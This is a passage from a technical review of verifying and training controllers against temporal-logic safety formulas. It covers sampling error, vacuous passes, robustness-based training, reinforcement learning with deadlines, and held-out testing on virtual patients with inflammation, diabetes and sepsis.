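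Even a reasonable sampling grid leaves some error. With a sample every 5 hours, a 15-hour window contains four samples. An infection that starts just after one sample and ends just before the fourth sample after it is visible at only three, so it passes despite lasting almost 20 hours. In general, an infection can exceed the limit by nearly one sampling interval without failing. Conversely, a load that dips below the threshold between samples may fail on the samples even though it satisfies the real limit. Chevallier and colleagues note more generally that the same underlying signal can satisfy or violate a formula depending on when it is sampled.

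### When samples are enough

Fainekos and Pappas worked out conditions under which a pass on the samples guarantees a pass at every moment in between:

- There is a known bound E(h) on how much the quantity can change over any period of length h.
- The largest gap between samples, Δ, is less than a third of the shortest interval in the formula. For the 15-hour limit, the gap must be under 5 hours.
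- If the run is finite, every interval in the formula is finite and the run is longer than the formula needs.
- The robustness on the samples is greater than E(Δ), for a stricter version of the formula in which every "eventually" interval is shorter by Δ at both ends and every "always" interval is longer by Δ at both ends.

The result carries over from the samples to continuous time if the signal can't move far enough between two samples to use up the margin. In one example, the signal is sin t + sin 2t, which never changes faster than 3 units per unit of time, so it can move by at most 0.6 between samples taken 0.2 apart. The robustness of the stricter formula is about 0.74, which is more than 0.6, so the original formula holds in continuous time. If the robustness had been 0.5, the check would have been inconclusive, and the remedy would have been to sample more often.

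A related theorem also covers violations. If the samples are evenly spaced and line up with the ends of the formula's intervals, and the run is long enough, the continuous-time robustness differs from the sampled robustness by at most E(Δ). A sampled robustness below −E(Δ) therefore proves that the real signal violates the formula.

These conditions are hard to meet for the infection clause. When the infection arrives, the load jumps instantly from zero to as much as 500, so its rate of change has no useful bound at that moment. The check would have to start just after the jump. Even then, the clause's robustness can't exceed 0.1, so the load would have to change by less than 0.1 between samples. A load that starts at 407 and halves every hour initially falls by about 280 units an hour, so the samples could be at most a little over a second apart.

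A logarithmic margin makes the task much easier. Suppose the load is sampled every half hour, and the model's equations guarantee that, after the jump, it can at most halve or double in that time. It is then enough to check that every window has a sample with a load below 0.05, half the threshold, between 0.5 and 14.5 hours after the window opens. A patient whose load starts at 407 and halves every hour gets just below 0.05 after 13 hours, in time for the first window. Proof tools that enclose the state between time steps also avoid the sampling problem.

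### Passes that owe nothing to the controller

A virtual patient who starts with no bacteria satisfies the infection clause whatever the controller does. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. The verdict is correct but is not evidence that the controller can handle an infection.

Palanques-Tost and colleagues trained on 400 virtual patients, combining 20 values for how fast the pro-inflammatory proteins fight bacteria with 20 starting bacterial loads, evenly spaced from 0 to 500. One load is zero, so 20 of the 400 patients pass the infection clause vacuously. They still have to satisfy the damage clause, so they have some use in training. The researchers raised the starting loads by 25 for the test set, so it contains no such patients.

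A pass can also provide little information about the controller when the patient does have an infection. An untreated patient's inflammation stays high and fights bacteria, so some patients might well clear the infection within the limit without the controller. Simulating every patient again with the controller's output fixed at zero would identify them. If a patient satisfies the infection clause both times, the pass shows only that the controller did not make the infection last too long. That still matters, because suppressing inflammation is dangerous, but it does not show that the controller helped to clear the infection.

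Missing samples can also produce vacuous passes. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of "always[1,2] P", which is true of any signal with no sample between times 1 and 2. In another example, the samples are close enough together, but the signal stops at time 2.4 and the last sample is at time 2. The formula "always[2.2,4.2] P" passes because no sample falls in its interval, even though P may be false between 2.2 and 2.4.

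### Trying the formula on test traces

All of these faults are hard to see in the formula but fairly obvious in a trace. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, included questions that asked whether a specific trace satisfied a given formula. The answers gave evidence of several distinct misconceptions. A clinician who reads a formula and agrees with it may therefore have misunderstood what it requires. According to the study, small changes to a trace might also change people's answers, which is a reason to use several traces for each limit.

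A short check before training could go like this:

1. For each clause, write down some traces that must pass and some that must fail, and record the expected verdicts before running anything. Include a pair on either side of every limit, such as infections of 14 and 16 hours, as well as a relapse, a patient with no infection and an infection that starts shortly before the run ends.
2. Evaluate the traces with the same code and time points that will score the controller. On a grid of 50 hours, a 40-hour infection placed between two samples would pass, and the sampling fault would be apparent immediately.
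3. Repeat the evaluation with samples twice as dense and a run twice as long, adjusting any interval that refers to the end of the run. Investigate every verdict that changes.
4. Simulate the virtual patients with the controller switched off, and count how many still pass each clause.
5. Show a clinician plots of the borderline traces without the formula or its verdicts, and ask which patients had acceptable care.

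The borderline traces should include cases where the formula works exactly as written, such as the patient with five 14-hour infections an hour apart. If the clinician finds that course unacceptable, whoever tightens the formula should run all the traces again, because a stricter clause can reject patients the clinician had accepted.

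## Training a controller to satisfy the formula

Robustness is a number that training can try to increase. Palanques-Tost and colleagues have equations for both the patient and the controller, so they can calculate how each weight affects robustness and adjust the weights to increase it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these equations, but it has particular trouble with time limits.

### The algorithm step by step

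The inflammation controller has six numbers to train: two input weights and a constant for each of its two molecular species. Palanques-Tost and colleagues start from random values and use the same 400 virtual patients throughout. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Simulate every patient with the controller connected. A numerical solver integrates the patient's equations and the circuit's equations together.
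2. Compute the robustness ρ of each trace.
3. Add up the loss, L = Σ max(0, −ρ), over all patients.
4. If L is zero, no training trace violates the formula, so stop.
5. Otherwise, compute how L would change with each weight, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.

Training also stops after 200 iterations if L never reaches zero.

Step 5 works because the solver computes its output through a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Software can apply the chain rule backwards through them, from the loss to the robustness, the trace, and finally the weights. A common alternative, the adjoint method, solves a second differential equation backwards in time, but the researchers avoid it because it can be inaccurate.

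The weights stand for chemical production rates, so they can't be negative. The program therefore updates log(w + 0.00001) instead of the weight w, then converts back. A step in log space multiplies the weight by a factor instead of adding to it, so even a large downward step leaves the weight at zero or above. (Strictly, the floor is −0.00001.)

A patient who satisfies the formula adds nothing to the loss. Suppose one patient fails with a robustness of −0.5 and ten pass with 0.1 each. The loss is 0.5. If the passes counted too, the total robustness would be +0.5, and training could leave the failure uncorrected because the passes outweighed it.

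### Stopping without a margin

The drawback of this loss is that it does not reward increasing a patient's robustness once the patient passes. A robustness of 0.001 and one of 0.1 both give a loss of zero, and the algorithm stops at the first weights for which every training patient passes. A patient slightly different from the training patients might then fail.

An earlier method from the same group does reward a margin. Krasowski, Palanques-Tost and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Biomolecular Models using Signal Temporal Logic*, use negative robustness as the loss, so it keeps falling after the formula holds. They also propose switching to a different loss at that point:

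L = −Σ ρj − β Σ log ρj

Here ρj is the robustness of clause j, and β is a constant. The first sum rewards improvement in every clause, even when the weakest one can't improve. The logarithm makes the loss rise steeply if any clause's margin approaches zero. This loss would suit the inflammation controller, whose bacteria margin can never exceed 0.1, so that taking the minimum over clauses leaves out almost all progress on tissue damage.

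Beaudin and colleagues make the margin itself a trainable number, ν. Their loss is the average of max(0, ν − ρ) − αν over the sampled starting states, with α set to 0.05. At the best value of ν, about 5% of the samples have a robustness below it, and minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average robustness of that worst 5%. They tried this on a simulated drone alongside the plain loss, max(0, −ρ). Fewer starting points converged with the trainable margin, but it gave the best worst-case robustness and a much steadier loss during training. (They also keep a store of failing cases to train on again, and follow training with a proof.)

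### Why some runs fail

Palanques-Tost and colleagues ran each of their three experiments from ten random starts and counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the training traces satisfied the formula.

| Task | Perceptrons | Training cases | Maximum iterations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control inflammation | 1 | 400 | 200 | 8 of 10 |
| Report a protein imbalance, constant inputs | 3 | 121 | 3,000 | 7 of 10 |
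| Report a protein imbalance, changing inputs | 3 | 150 | 400 | 4 of 10 |

An inflammation run counted as successful could therefore still leave up to 40 of the 400 training patients in violation. Ten runs are too few to tell which task is hardest, because a gap as wide as 8 to 4 would turn up about one time in six even if two tasks were equally hard.

The researchers suspect that the minimums and maximums in the robustness calculation contribute to the failures. In the earlier example, the patient's load was still 0.6 at hour 15, and the robustness of −0.5 depends on that reading alone. Lowering the load at hour 10 from 12 to 1 would be real progress, but the robustness would not change unless the reading at hour 15 changed too. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, call this the shadowing problem, in which improving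 one part of a requirement doesn't affect the score unless that part is currently the worst.

Shadowing is especially awkward when reducing one harm can worsen another. The earlier patient fails the damage clause by 20 and the infection clause by 0.5, so the gradient reflects only damage. The update therefore suppresses inflammation, which can prolong the infection. The infection does not affect that patient's gradient until its margin falls below the damage margin, and the direction of the update can then change abruptly.

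A smooth approximation lets every part count a little. Krasowski and colleagues replace the minimum of two margins s1 and s2 with a weighted average that favours the smaller one:

(s1·e^(−νs1) + s2·e^(−νs2)) / (e^(−νs1) + e^(−νs2))

In this formula, ν sets how strongly the average favours the smaller margin. With margins of −0.1 and 1, the true minimum is −0.1, which is a failure. The formula gives about 0.17 when ν is 1, which looks like a pass, and about −0.1 when ν is 10. A large ν makes the result more accurate but brings back the abrupt changes.

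Some such compromise is unavoidable. Singh and Saha cite an earlier proof that no score for "and" can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, meaning that its sign always matches the verdict.
- It is idempotent, meaning that "φ and φ" scores the same as φ.
- It is smooth, meaning that it has no abrupt changes of slope.

They give up soundness in their training score, arguing that a reward only has to point training in the right direction. They then use ordinary robustness to judge whether the trained controller is safe. Using separate measures for training and judging seems right. Palanques-Tost and colleagues instead trained on exact robustness, so that a loss of zero would mean that every training trace satisfies the formula. They haven't compared exact robustness with a smooth version on these tasks, so their explanation for the failed runs remains a hypothesis.

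The starting weights may also have contributed to the failures, at least for the inflammation controller. The researchers draw them from a standard distribution centred on zero and replace negative draws with zero, so about half start at zero. In log space, zero is at about −11.5 and a weight of 0.1 is at about −2.3. With steps of about 0.005, the learning rate for this task, 200 iterations move a weight by only about 1 in log space. A connection that starts at zero might therefore stay near zero unless the optimiser takes much larger steps, as theirs can when successive gradients point in the same direction. Printing the initial and final weights of the two failed runs would be an easy way to check this.

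### Why time limits are hard for reinforcement learning

The method above needs a differentiable patient model. Reinforcement learning doesn't, but its standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward. A 15-hour limit breaks that assumption. Two patients may both have a bacterial load of 5 now, but if one has been infected for 2 hours and the other for 14, only the second is about to violate the limit.

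For this limit, the state needs only one extra variable, a clock that returns to zero whenever the load is at or below 0.1 and otherwise counts the hours. A policy can then treat the two patients differently, and the reward can penalise any moment when the clock passes 15.

The molecular circuit has no such clock. A past input's effect on the difference between its two species decays at a rate of β = 1, so less than 1% remains after five time units. Gradient training can still score the circuit on the 15-hour limit, because the loss covers the whole trace. But the circuit can't track how long an infection has lasted, so it needs a response to bacteria and damage that works for both early and late infections.

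A more general remedy is to give the policy its recent history. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a paper on causation-guided reinforcement learning, use enough past states to cover the formula's time window. For a 15-hour limit with readings every half hour, that means 31 states. They also replace the reward, because the robustness of "always" is a running minimum and stays low after one bad violation, however well the policy does afterwards. Their new reward measures how close the current moment is to causing a violation of its own.

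The experiments tested the new reward on four simulated control tasks, with formulas that combine "always eventually within t" with safety limits. Training on ordinary robustness failed on two of them, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. With the new reward, the policies satisfied the whole formula in 43% and 71% of test episodes. This is a clear improvement, but the policies are still far from safe.

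*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) chooses a specific time for each "eventually" and then trains a policy to reach each goal at its chosen time. It excludes "always eventually" formulas, which would need a separate choice for every moment covered by the "always". The 15-hour limit has this form.

### Reward machines and tubes

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, generate the necessary clocks automatically from the formula. Their program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. When a condition with a deadline takes effect, the automaton starts a clock. The list of running clocks becomes part of the state, and the reward at each step depends on how much of the requirement has not been violated.

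In the worked example, an object must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5, and from then on must return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The full reward per step is 0.1. Readings near an edge of the region count as partly inside and partly outside, to allow for measurement error.

| Position | What the machine does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Starts enforcing the return rule, by the policy's choice | 0.1 |
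| 3.1 | Counts the object as 60% inside; puts a share of 0.2 on timer A | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | Counts it as 50% inside; closes half of timer A and puts 0.2 on timer B | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | Counts it as inside; closes timer B in time, but timer A has reached 1.2 | 0.09 |

The 0.1 left on timer A becomes a permanent failure, so the reward can never return to its full value. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. But in practice one can only estimate the expected reward from a finite number of runs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trained policy satisfies the formula.

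They tested the method on five simulated tasks, one with a cart and pole and four with robot arms or hands. The policy had to visit two regions in order, stay within safe limits and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Competing policies either received up to 500 past readings or used a neural network with its own memory, and were trained on robustness. They did much worse when the formula included the 30-step limit, while the reward machine still reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates. The reward machine's main limitation is memory, because a formula can open many timers at once and the program discards new ones when the list is full. For the 15-hour limit alone, the single clock described earlier would be simpler.

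In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) construct a tube before training, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trace that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The policy receives the current time as an extra input but needs no history, and its reward is the distance to the tube's wall, positive inside and negative outside. They tested the method on a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a simulated spacecraft. The cart briefly left its tube, and the researchers acknowledge that the method gives no hard safety guarantee.

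A tube fixes in advance when each requirement must be met. This suits a robot on a schedule better than a patient, whose infection could start at any time. In the inflammation simulations, bacteria always arrive at time 200, so a tube could require a low bacterial load from time 215. But a policy trained on that tube could learn to rely on the arrival time, and fail to control the infection in a patient infected at time 300.

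### When training and testing share a formula

Palanques-Tost and colleagues use the same formula to train the controller, to decide which runs succeeded and to calculate the 99% pass rate on held-out patients. Testing on new patients can show that a controller works only for the patients it was trained on, but it can't reveal a fault in the formula, because the test uses the same formula.

The robustness of the damage clause depends only on the last sample. A patient whose damage stays at 600 for 720 hours and ends at 100 adds nothing to the loss, so training will not correct this course. If letting damage rise made infections easier to clear, training could even push the controller towards it, and held-out patients who followed it would still pass. The one virtual patient whose traces appear in the paper does not behave this way, but the pass rate cannot show whether others do.

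When a formula is too strict, low scores make the fault visible. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal within 40 steps, but it started so far away that it needed about 200. Every method scored zero, which led the researchers to the cause. A formula that is too lenient produces high scores, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

The remedy is to judge the controller on measures not used in its training. Singh and Saha, for example, also report the distance their simulated robots covered and the effort they used. For the inflammation controller, suitable measures would be each patient's longest unbroken infection, peak damage and total hours above the damage limit, calculated from closely spaced samples. These require new simulations but no retraining. They should not be used to choose between training runs, because a measure used to select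 the controller becomes part of its training target.

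## Testing the controller on patients it was not trained on

A held-out sweep runs a trained controller on virtual patients from outside the training set and counts how many satisfy the requirement. The result depends heavily on which patients the researchers choose. Palanques-Tost and colleagues' inflammation controller met the requirement on 99% of its test patients, but most of those patients were almost identical to training patients. When insulin policies were moved from one simulated patient to nine quite different ones, time in the healthy glucose range fell by about ten percentage points.

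### Choosing the test patients

A patient model can have dozens of parameters. A sweep usually varies a few of them and fixes the rest, so its result applies only to variation in those few. The sweep for the inflammation controller varies only the bacteria-killing rate p and the starting load of bacteria. Everything else, including the time of infection, is the same for every test patient.

Each varying parameter also needs a range. Testing at values between the training values shows whether the controller can interpolate, and testing beyond the training range shows whether it can extrapolate. Extrapolation is the harder test only if the values outside the training range make treatment more difficult.

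With two parameters, a grid works well. Twenty values of each give 400 patients, and a map of the results shows where the failures are. With five parameters, the same grid would need 3.2 million patients, so researchers draw combinations at random. Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Precision medicine as a control problem*, drew 500 patients to test a policy for simulated sepsis. They took 100 from each of five bands of untreated mortality to include both mild and severe cases. Random draws also let researchers estimate the failure rate in the population they sample from.

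A sweep can also imitate the errors that occur in real treatment. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) adds several to simulated diabetes care. Carbohydrate estimates are typically off by 10% and insulin doses by 1%, and the glucose sensor drifts, picks up noise and sometimes drops a reading. The inflammation sweep has no such errors. Its controller responds to the exact levels of bacteria and damage, and Palanques-Tost and colleagues leave noise to future work.

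### Where the 99% comes from

Palanques-Tost and colleagues average the test results over the eight training runs that succeeded. Leaving out the other two is reasonable because their failure was obvious before testing.

Eight runs on 400 test patients make 3,200 tests, so an average of 99% means about 32 failures. There might be four in every run, or 32 in one run and none in the other seven. Anyone who wanted to build the circuit would need to know how the failures were distributed, but the researchers report only the average and don't identify the patients whose tests failed.

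They made the test grid by shifting the training grid by 0.5 in p and by 25 in load. If the values are evenly spaced and include both ends of each range, the two grids compare as follows:

| | Killing rate p | Starting load |
|---|---|---|
| Training values | 12 to 15, in steps of 0.158 | 0 to 500, in steps of 26.3 |
| Test values | 12.5 to 15.5 | 25 to 525 |
| Shift, in training steps | 3.17 | 0.95 |
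| Distance from test value to nearest training value, inside the range | 0.026 | 1.3 |
| Test values above the training range | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Both shifts are close to a whole number of steps, so the test grid nearly coincides with the training grid. For example, the first test patient has p = 12.5 and a load of 25, and the training set contains a patient with p = 12.47 and a load of 26.3. Of the 400 test patients, 304 lie inside the training range, and each of these has a training patient this close. The other 96 lie outside it, but 19 of them are only just outside, at p = 15.03, and have equally close neighbours in the training set.

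In a model made of differential equations, two patients this similar normally have almost identical traces, so for about four-fifths of the test set, the sweep nearly repeats the training results. It could expose a controller that passes on its training patients by only a tiny margin, which this training method allows, but it is a weak test of how the controller performs in the gaps between training patients.

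A shift of half a step, 0.079 in p and 13.2 in load, would have put the test patients midway between the training values. The molecular circuit that reports a protein imbalance was tested this way with constant inputs. Its training values are 0.1 apart and the shift is 0.05, and all seven successful runs passed every test case. For changing inputs, the test used new random inputs generated by the same process as in training, and the four successful runs averaged 94%.

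The shift in p also makes the test easier, since a higher p should make an infection easier to clear. Training used values from 12 to 15, while the test set includes values above 15 and none below 12.5. The higher loads should make infections harder to clear, but only 20 test patients have a load above 500, and theirs is 525. The patient in the published plots has p = 15, the easiest value in the training range.

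A harder sweep might use p from 11 to 12 and loads from 500 to 600. Some of those patients might fail under any controller of this kind. The circuit can only suppress inflammation, which fights the infection, so bacteria should clear fastest without the circuit. If an infection lasts more than 15 hours even in an untreated patient, the controller did not cause the failure, and it would make sense to count that patient separately.

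### From one patient with diabetes to nine others

Kwon and colleagues made the difference between training and testing much larger. They used eight published algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which maximise a reward while trying to keep the expected total cost below a limit. The cost rises when glucose is too high or too low, and rises more steeply when it is too low. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a meal, a bolus (a single dose of insulin) or both.

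The benchmark covers three treatments (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained every algorithm on one virtual patient in one-day episodes. They then ran the policies for seven days on nine other patients, whose insulin sensitivity and absorption rates differ in ways the policy can't observe. The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

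The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last three columns show the change after the researchers added a shield, a safety check described below.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Change | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
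| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on patients they were not trained on. A loss of ten points is about 2.4 hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on a standard index of glucose risk as an example of safe control. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the unseen ones. The eighth, PCPO, improved slightly, but its time in range was only 37% on its training patients, so the improvement means little.

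The algorithms enforce the cost limit in different ways. PPO-Lag, for instance, penalizes cost and raises the penalty whenever the total exceeds the limit, while CPO restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within it. Since their losses are so similar despite these differences, the likely cause is the training set of one patient. A policy that meets an average cost limit for one patient may still be unsafe for someone with a different insulin sensitivity. The longer test is a less likely cause, because the researchers seem to have scored the training patients over seven days too. Training on many varied patients might shrink the gap, but a benchmark with one training patient per group can't be used to measure by how much.

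### A shield that forecasts glucose

A shield checks actions during treatment and leaves the trained policy itself unchanged. Kwon and colleagues' version works roughly as follows at each decision:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours rescue carbohydrates and penalises insulin.
2. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the policy's most likely boluses, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
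3. It penalises any pair whose forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

A neural network forecasts glucose using a set of basic curves it has learned. For each patient, it finds the mix of curves that best fits their earlier readings, so it can adapt to someone new without retraining. Forecasting pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates.

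The shield increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment. The researchers report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but the eight gains in their table average 4.5. The higher figure roughly fits only without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse. (The shield's gains also can't simply be added to the scores for unseen patients, because the unshielded scores in the two comparisons differ by up to three points.)

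Kwon and colleagues compared this forecasting shield with a simpler one based on fixed rules. The simple shield forces carbohydrates when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250 unless a lot of insulin is still active. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the simple shield cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%. The forecasting shield cut low-glucose events almost as far, to 4.0%, with high-glucose events at 2.4% and time in range at 85.8%. It is unclear what these event rates measure, but they can't be shares of time, because one policy spent only 86.7% of its time in range but had event rates of 0.11% and zero.

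The forecasting shield adjusts the policy's own preferences, so it helps a bad policy very little. PCPO gained at most 3 points, and without a pump it did better under the fixed rules (47.3% of time in range, against 45.4%). Three other algorithms produced more variable glucose with the shield when patients had no pump. For one of them, TRPO-Lag, low events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% but high events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the extra variability to rescue carbohydrates and consider it clinically necessary. Forecasting also lengthened CPO's test from 11 seconds to 346, although this matters less when decisions are five minutes apart.

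The researchers also prove a theorem about low glucose. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield's lower threshold is 70 + ε, it permits only actions whose forecast glucose stays at or above 70 + ε. When the forecast is as accurate as assumed, the true glucose is at most ε below the forecast, so it stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The same argument in reverse covers high glucose.

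The theorem requires a limit, ε, on the largest overestimate in the whole forecast. A threshold of 80 makes ε equal to 10 mg/dL, which Kwon and colleagues justify as about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. But that figure describes a typical error, not the largest one. In another of their tests, on unseen data, the mean error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL and was highest for children with type 1 diabetes. They do not explain why these errors are larger. The 4.4 mg/dL figure may come from patients whose data were also used to train the predictor. If the larger errors are the relevant ones, an allowance of 10 mg/dL would often be too small.

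The shield in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem, and the theorem itself covers less than a day of treatment would require:

- A penalty makes a flagged action less likely but does not forbid it. The smallest penalty divides the action's odds by about 148. If the policy prefers an unsafe dose to a safe one by 999 to 1, the shielded policy still picks the unsafe dose 87% of the time.
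- Forecasting pauses between 60 and 80, where a dangerous low is closest.
- The shield checks only the policy's most likely boluses. Penalising those makes an unchecked bolus relatively more likely.
- The accuracy condition applies to an action fixed in advance. The shield permits actions whose forecasts look safe, which favours those whose forecasts are too high.
- The probability applies to one forecast, and a day contains 288 decisions. With α at 1%, the theorem would allow an average of almost three bad forecasts a day.

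The measured gains are therefore better evidence for this shield than the theorem is.

### Sepsis sweeps in simulation

In 2018, Petersen and colleagues had already trained a policy on a single kind of patient, and it transferred far better. Their patient model tracks individual immune cells on a grid of 101 by 101 points, along with 12 cytokines, the signalling proteins that increase or reduce inflammation. Five parameters define a kind of patient, including the size of the initial injury, the invasiveness of the microbe and the resilience of the host. The policy receives 21 totals for the whole body, including infection and tissue damage, but not these five parameters. It can raise or lower all 12 cytokines roughly every half hour.

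The researchers trained the policy on one combination of parameters, for which 46% of untreated patients died. Under the trained policy, none did. They then ran it 50 times on each of the 500 random combinations, which spanned the whole range that earlier work had found clinically plausible. Mortality fell from 46% to 0.8%. (The abstract gives the untreated average as 49%.)

In 460 of the combinations, no deaths occurred in 50 runs. The 0.8% mortality amounts to about 200 deaths in 25,000 runs, all of which occurred in the other 40 combinations, where mortality averaged about 10%. In one of those 40, the policy made no difference.

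It isn't obvious why this policy transferred so well when the insulin policies did not. One possible reason is that the sepsis model is highly random, so a single set of parameters produces many different courses of illness during training. The policy also had unusually detailed measurements and control over every cytokine in the model. Survival is also a less strict measure than time in range, because a patient can be badly controlled for days and still recover.

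Cockrell, Larie and An (2022), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, used the same patient model with more realistic limits on treatment. Their policy could act only every six hours, on six cytokines for which drugs exist, and could not see the total infection or damage. They trained it on one combination of parameters and tested it on four others that they selected:

| Case | Host resilience | Invasiveness | Toxicity | Initial infection | Recovered, untreated | Recovered, treated |
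|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 61% | 90% |
| Test 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 81% |
| Test 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 16% | 56% |
| Test 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 19% | 52% |
| Test 4 | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 37% | 83% |

The policy helped in every case, but between 17% and 48% of the test patients still did not recover within 21 days. Test 3 had the lowest recovery rate under treatment, even though it has the same resilience and invasiveness as the training case, a less toxic microbe and only a slightly larger initial infection. A modest change in parameters can evidently change outcomes a lot in this model, and four cases are too few to map where the policy fails. They also do not allow a fair comparison with the 2018 result, because the test patients, the time limit and the treatment all changed.

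Researchers still simulate this kind of illness. The inflammation controller from 2025 balances the same two harms in a much simpler patient model, and the MedGym benchmark from 2026 includes simulated sepsis patients. But in the wider field, evaluation on hospital records is still far more common than testing in simulation, as the 50 studies reviewed by Frost and colleagues show.

### When the evaluation inherits a fault in the data

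Evaluating a new policy on records means using the results of treatment that someone else chose to estimate how the policy would have performed. Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial to test whether this estimate is reliable when researchers group the records into fixed time windows, as they did in most of the 50 studies.

The trial used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A moderately good policy stood in for the clinician and generated the records, adjusting insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Frost and colleagues then trained three algorithms on several versions of these records. One version kept the original timing, one treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and two grouped the data into windows of two or four hours. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the resulting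 policies on the six test patients, again with irregular decision times.

Two of the three algorithms try to improve on the treatment in the records, and the third only imitates it. The first two clearly beat the stand-in clinician when trained on records with the original timing. When trained on four-hour windows, all three did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records.

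The standard evaluation did not detect the harm. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second model learns from the records to predict a policy's total reward. For policies trained on grouped data, it predicted total rewards 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

Grouping records into time windows can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose spikes at 9:00 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:14. With four-hour windows, the recommended method pairs the insulin given between 8:00 and 12:00 with the average glucose between 4:00 and 8:00. The spike then seems to come after the insulin increase it caused. In intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where an insulin adjustment followed an abnormal reading, even with one-hour windows.

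The fault became visible only when the policies ran in the simulator with irregular decision times. Testing on held-out patients missed it because the evaluation used only those patients' starting states, and the model that predicted the rewards was trained on the grouped records.

The effect could be larger or smaller on a real ward. Decision times in the simulation were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas clinicians react faster when a patient deteriorates. The simulated records were also simpler than real ones, which may have made the policies more sensitive to the information lost in grouping. Even so, a good score on grouped records is poor grounds for starting a trial in patients, and testing the policy first in a simulator with irregular timing would be an easy precaution.

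## What a pass rate does and does not establish

To conclude from a high pass rate that a controller is safe, one has to accept five premises:

1. A patient who satisfies the formula has had acceptable treatment.
2. The controller that passed is the one that patients would receive.
3. The tested patients are a fair guide to the untested ones in the same range.
4. The range, and the mix of patients within it, match the people who would receive the treatment.
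5. Real patients respond as the model's equations predict.

The faults in the inflammation formula make it doubtful that a pass means acceptable treatment. Only data from outside the simulation can show whether real patients respond like virtual ones. The other three premises would need checking even if the formula and the model were perfect.

### What 400 passes can show

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction ε of the patients in a range, and someone tests it on N patients drawn independently at random. Each patient passes with probability 1 − ε, so all N pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

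ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is roughly 3/N

If the true failure rate were above this limit, N passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Random tests, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 fails therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Running that many is often practical in simulation. *SENTIL*, a 2026 paper on a tool of the same name, describes 1,000 simulated days with an insulin pump, with variation in six patient features and in glucose sensor noise. These took 4.3 minutes, so 30,000 would take a little over two hours at the same speed.

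When some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate. For 4 failures in 400 random tests (a 99% pass rate), the limit is about 2.3%, more than twice the observed failure rate.

### One controller, chosen in advance

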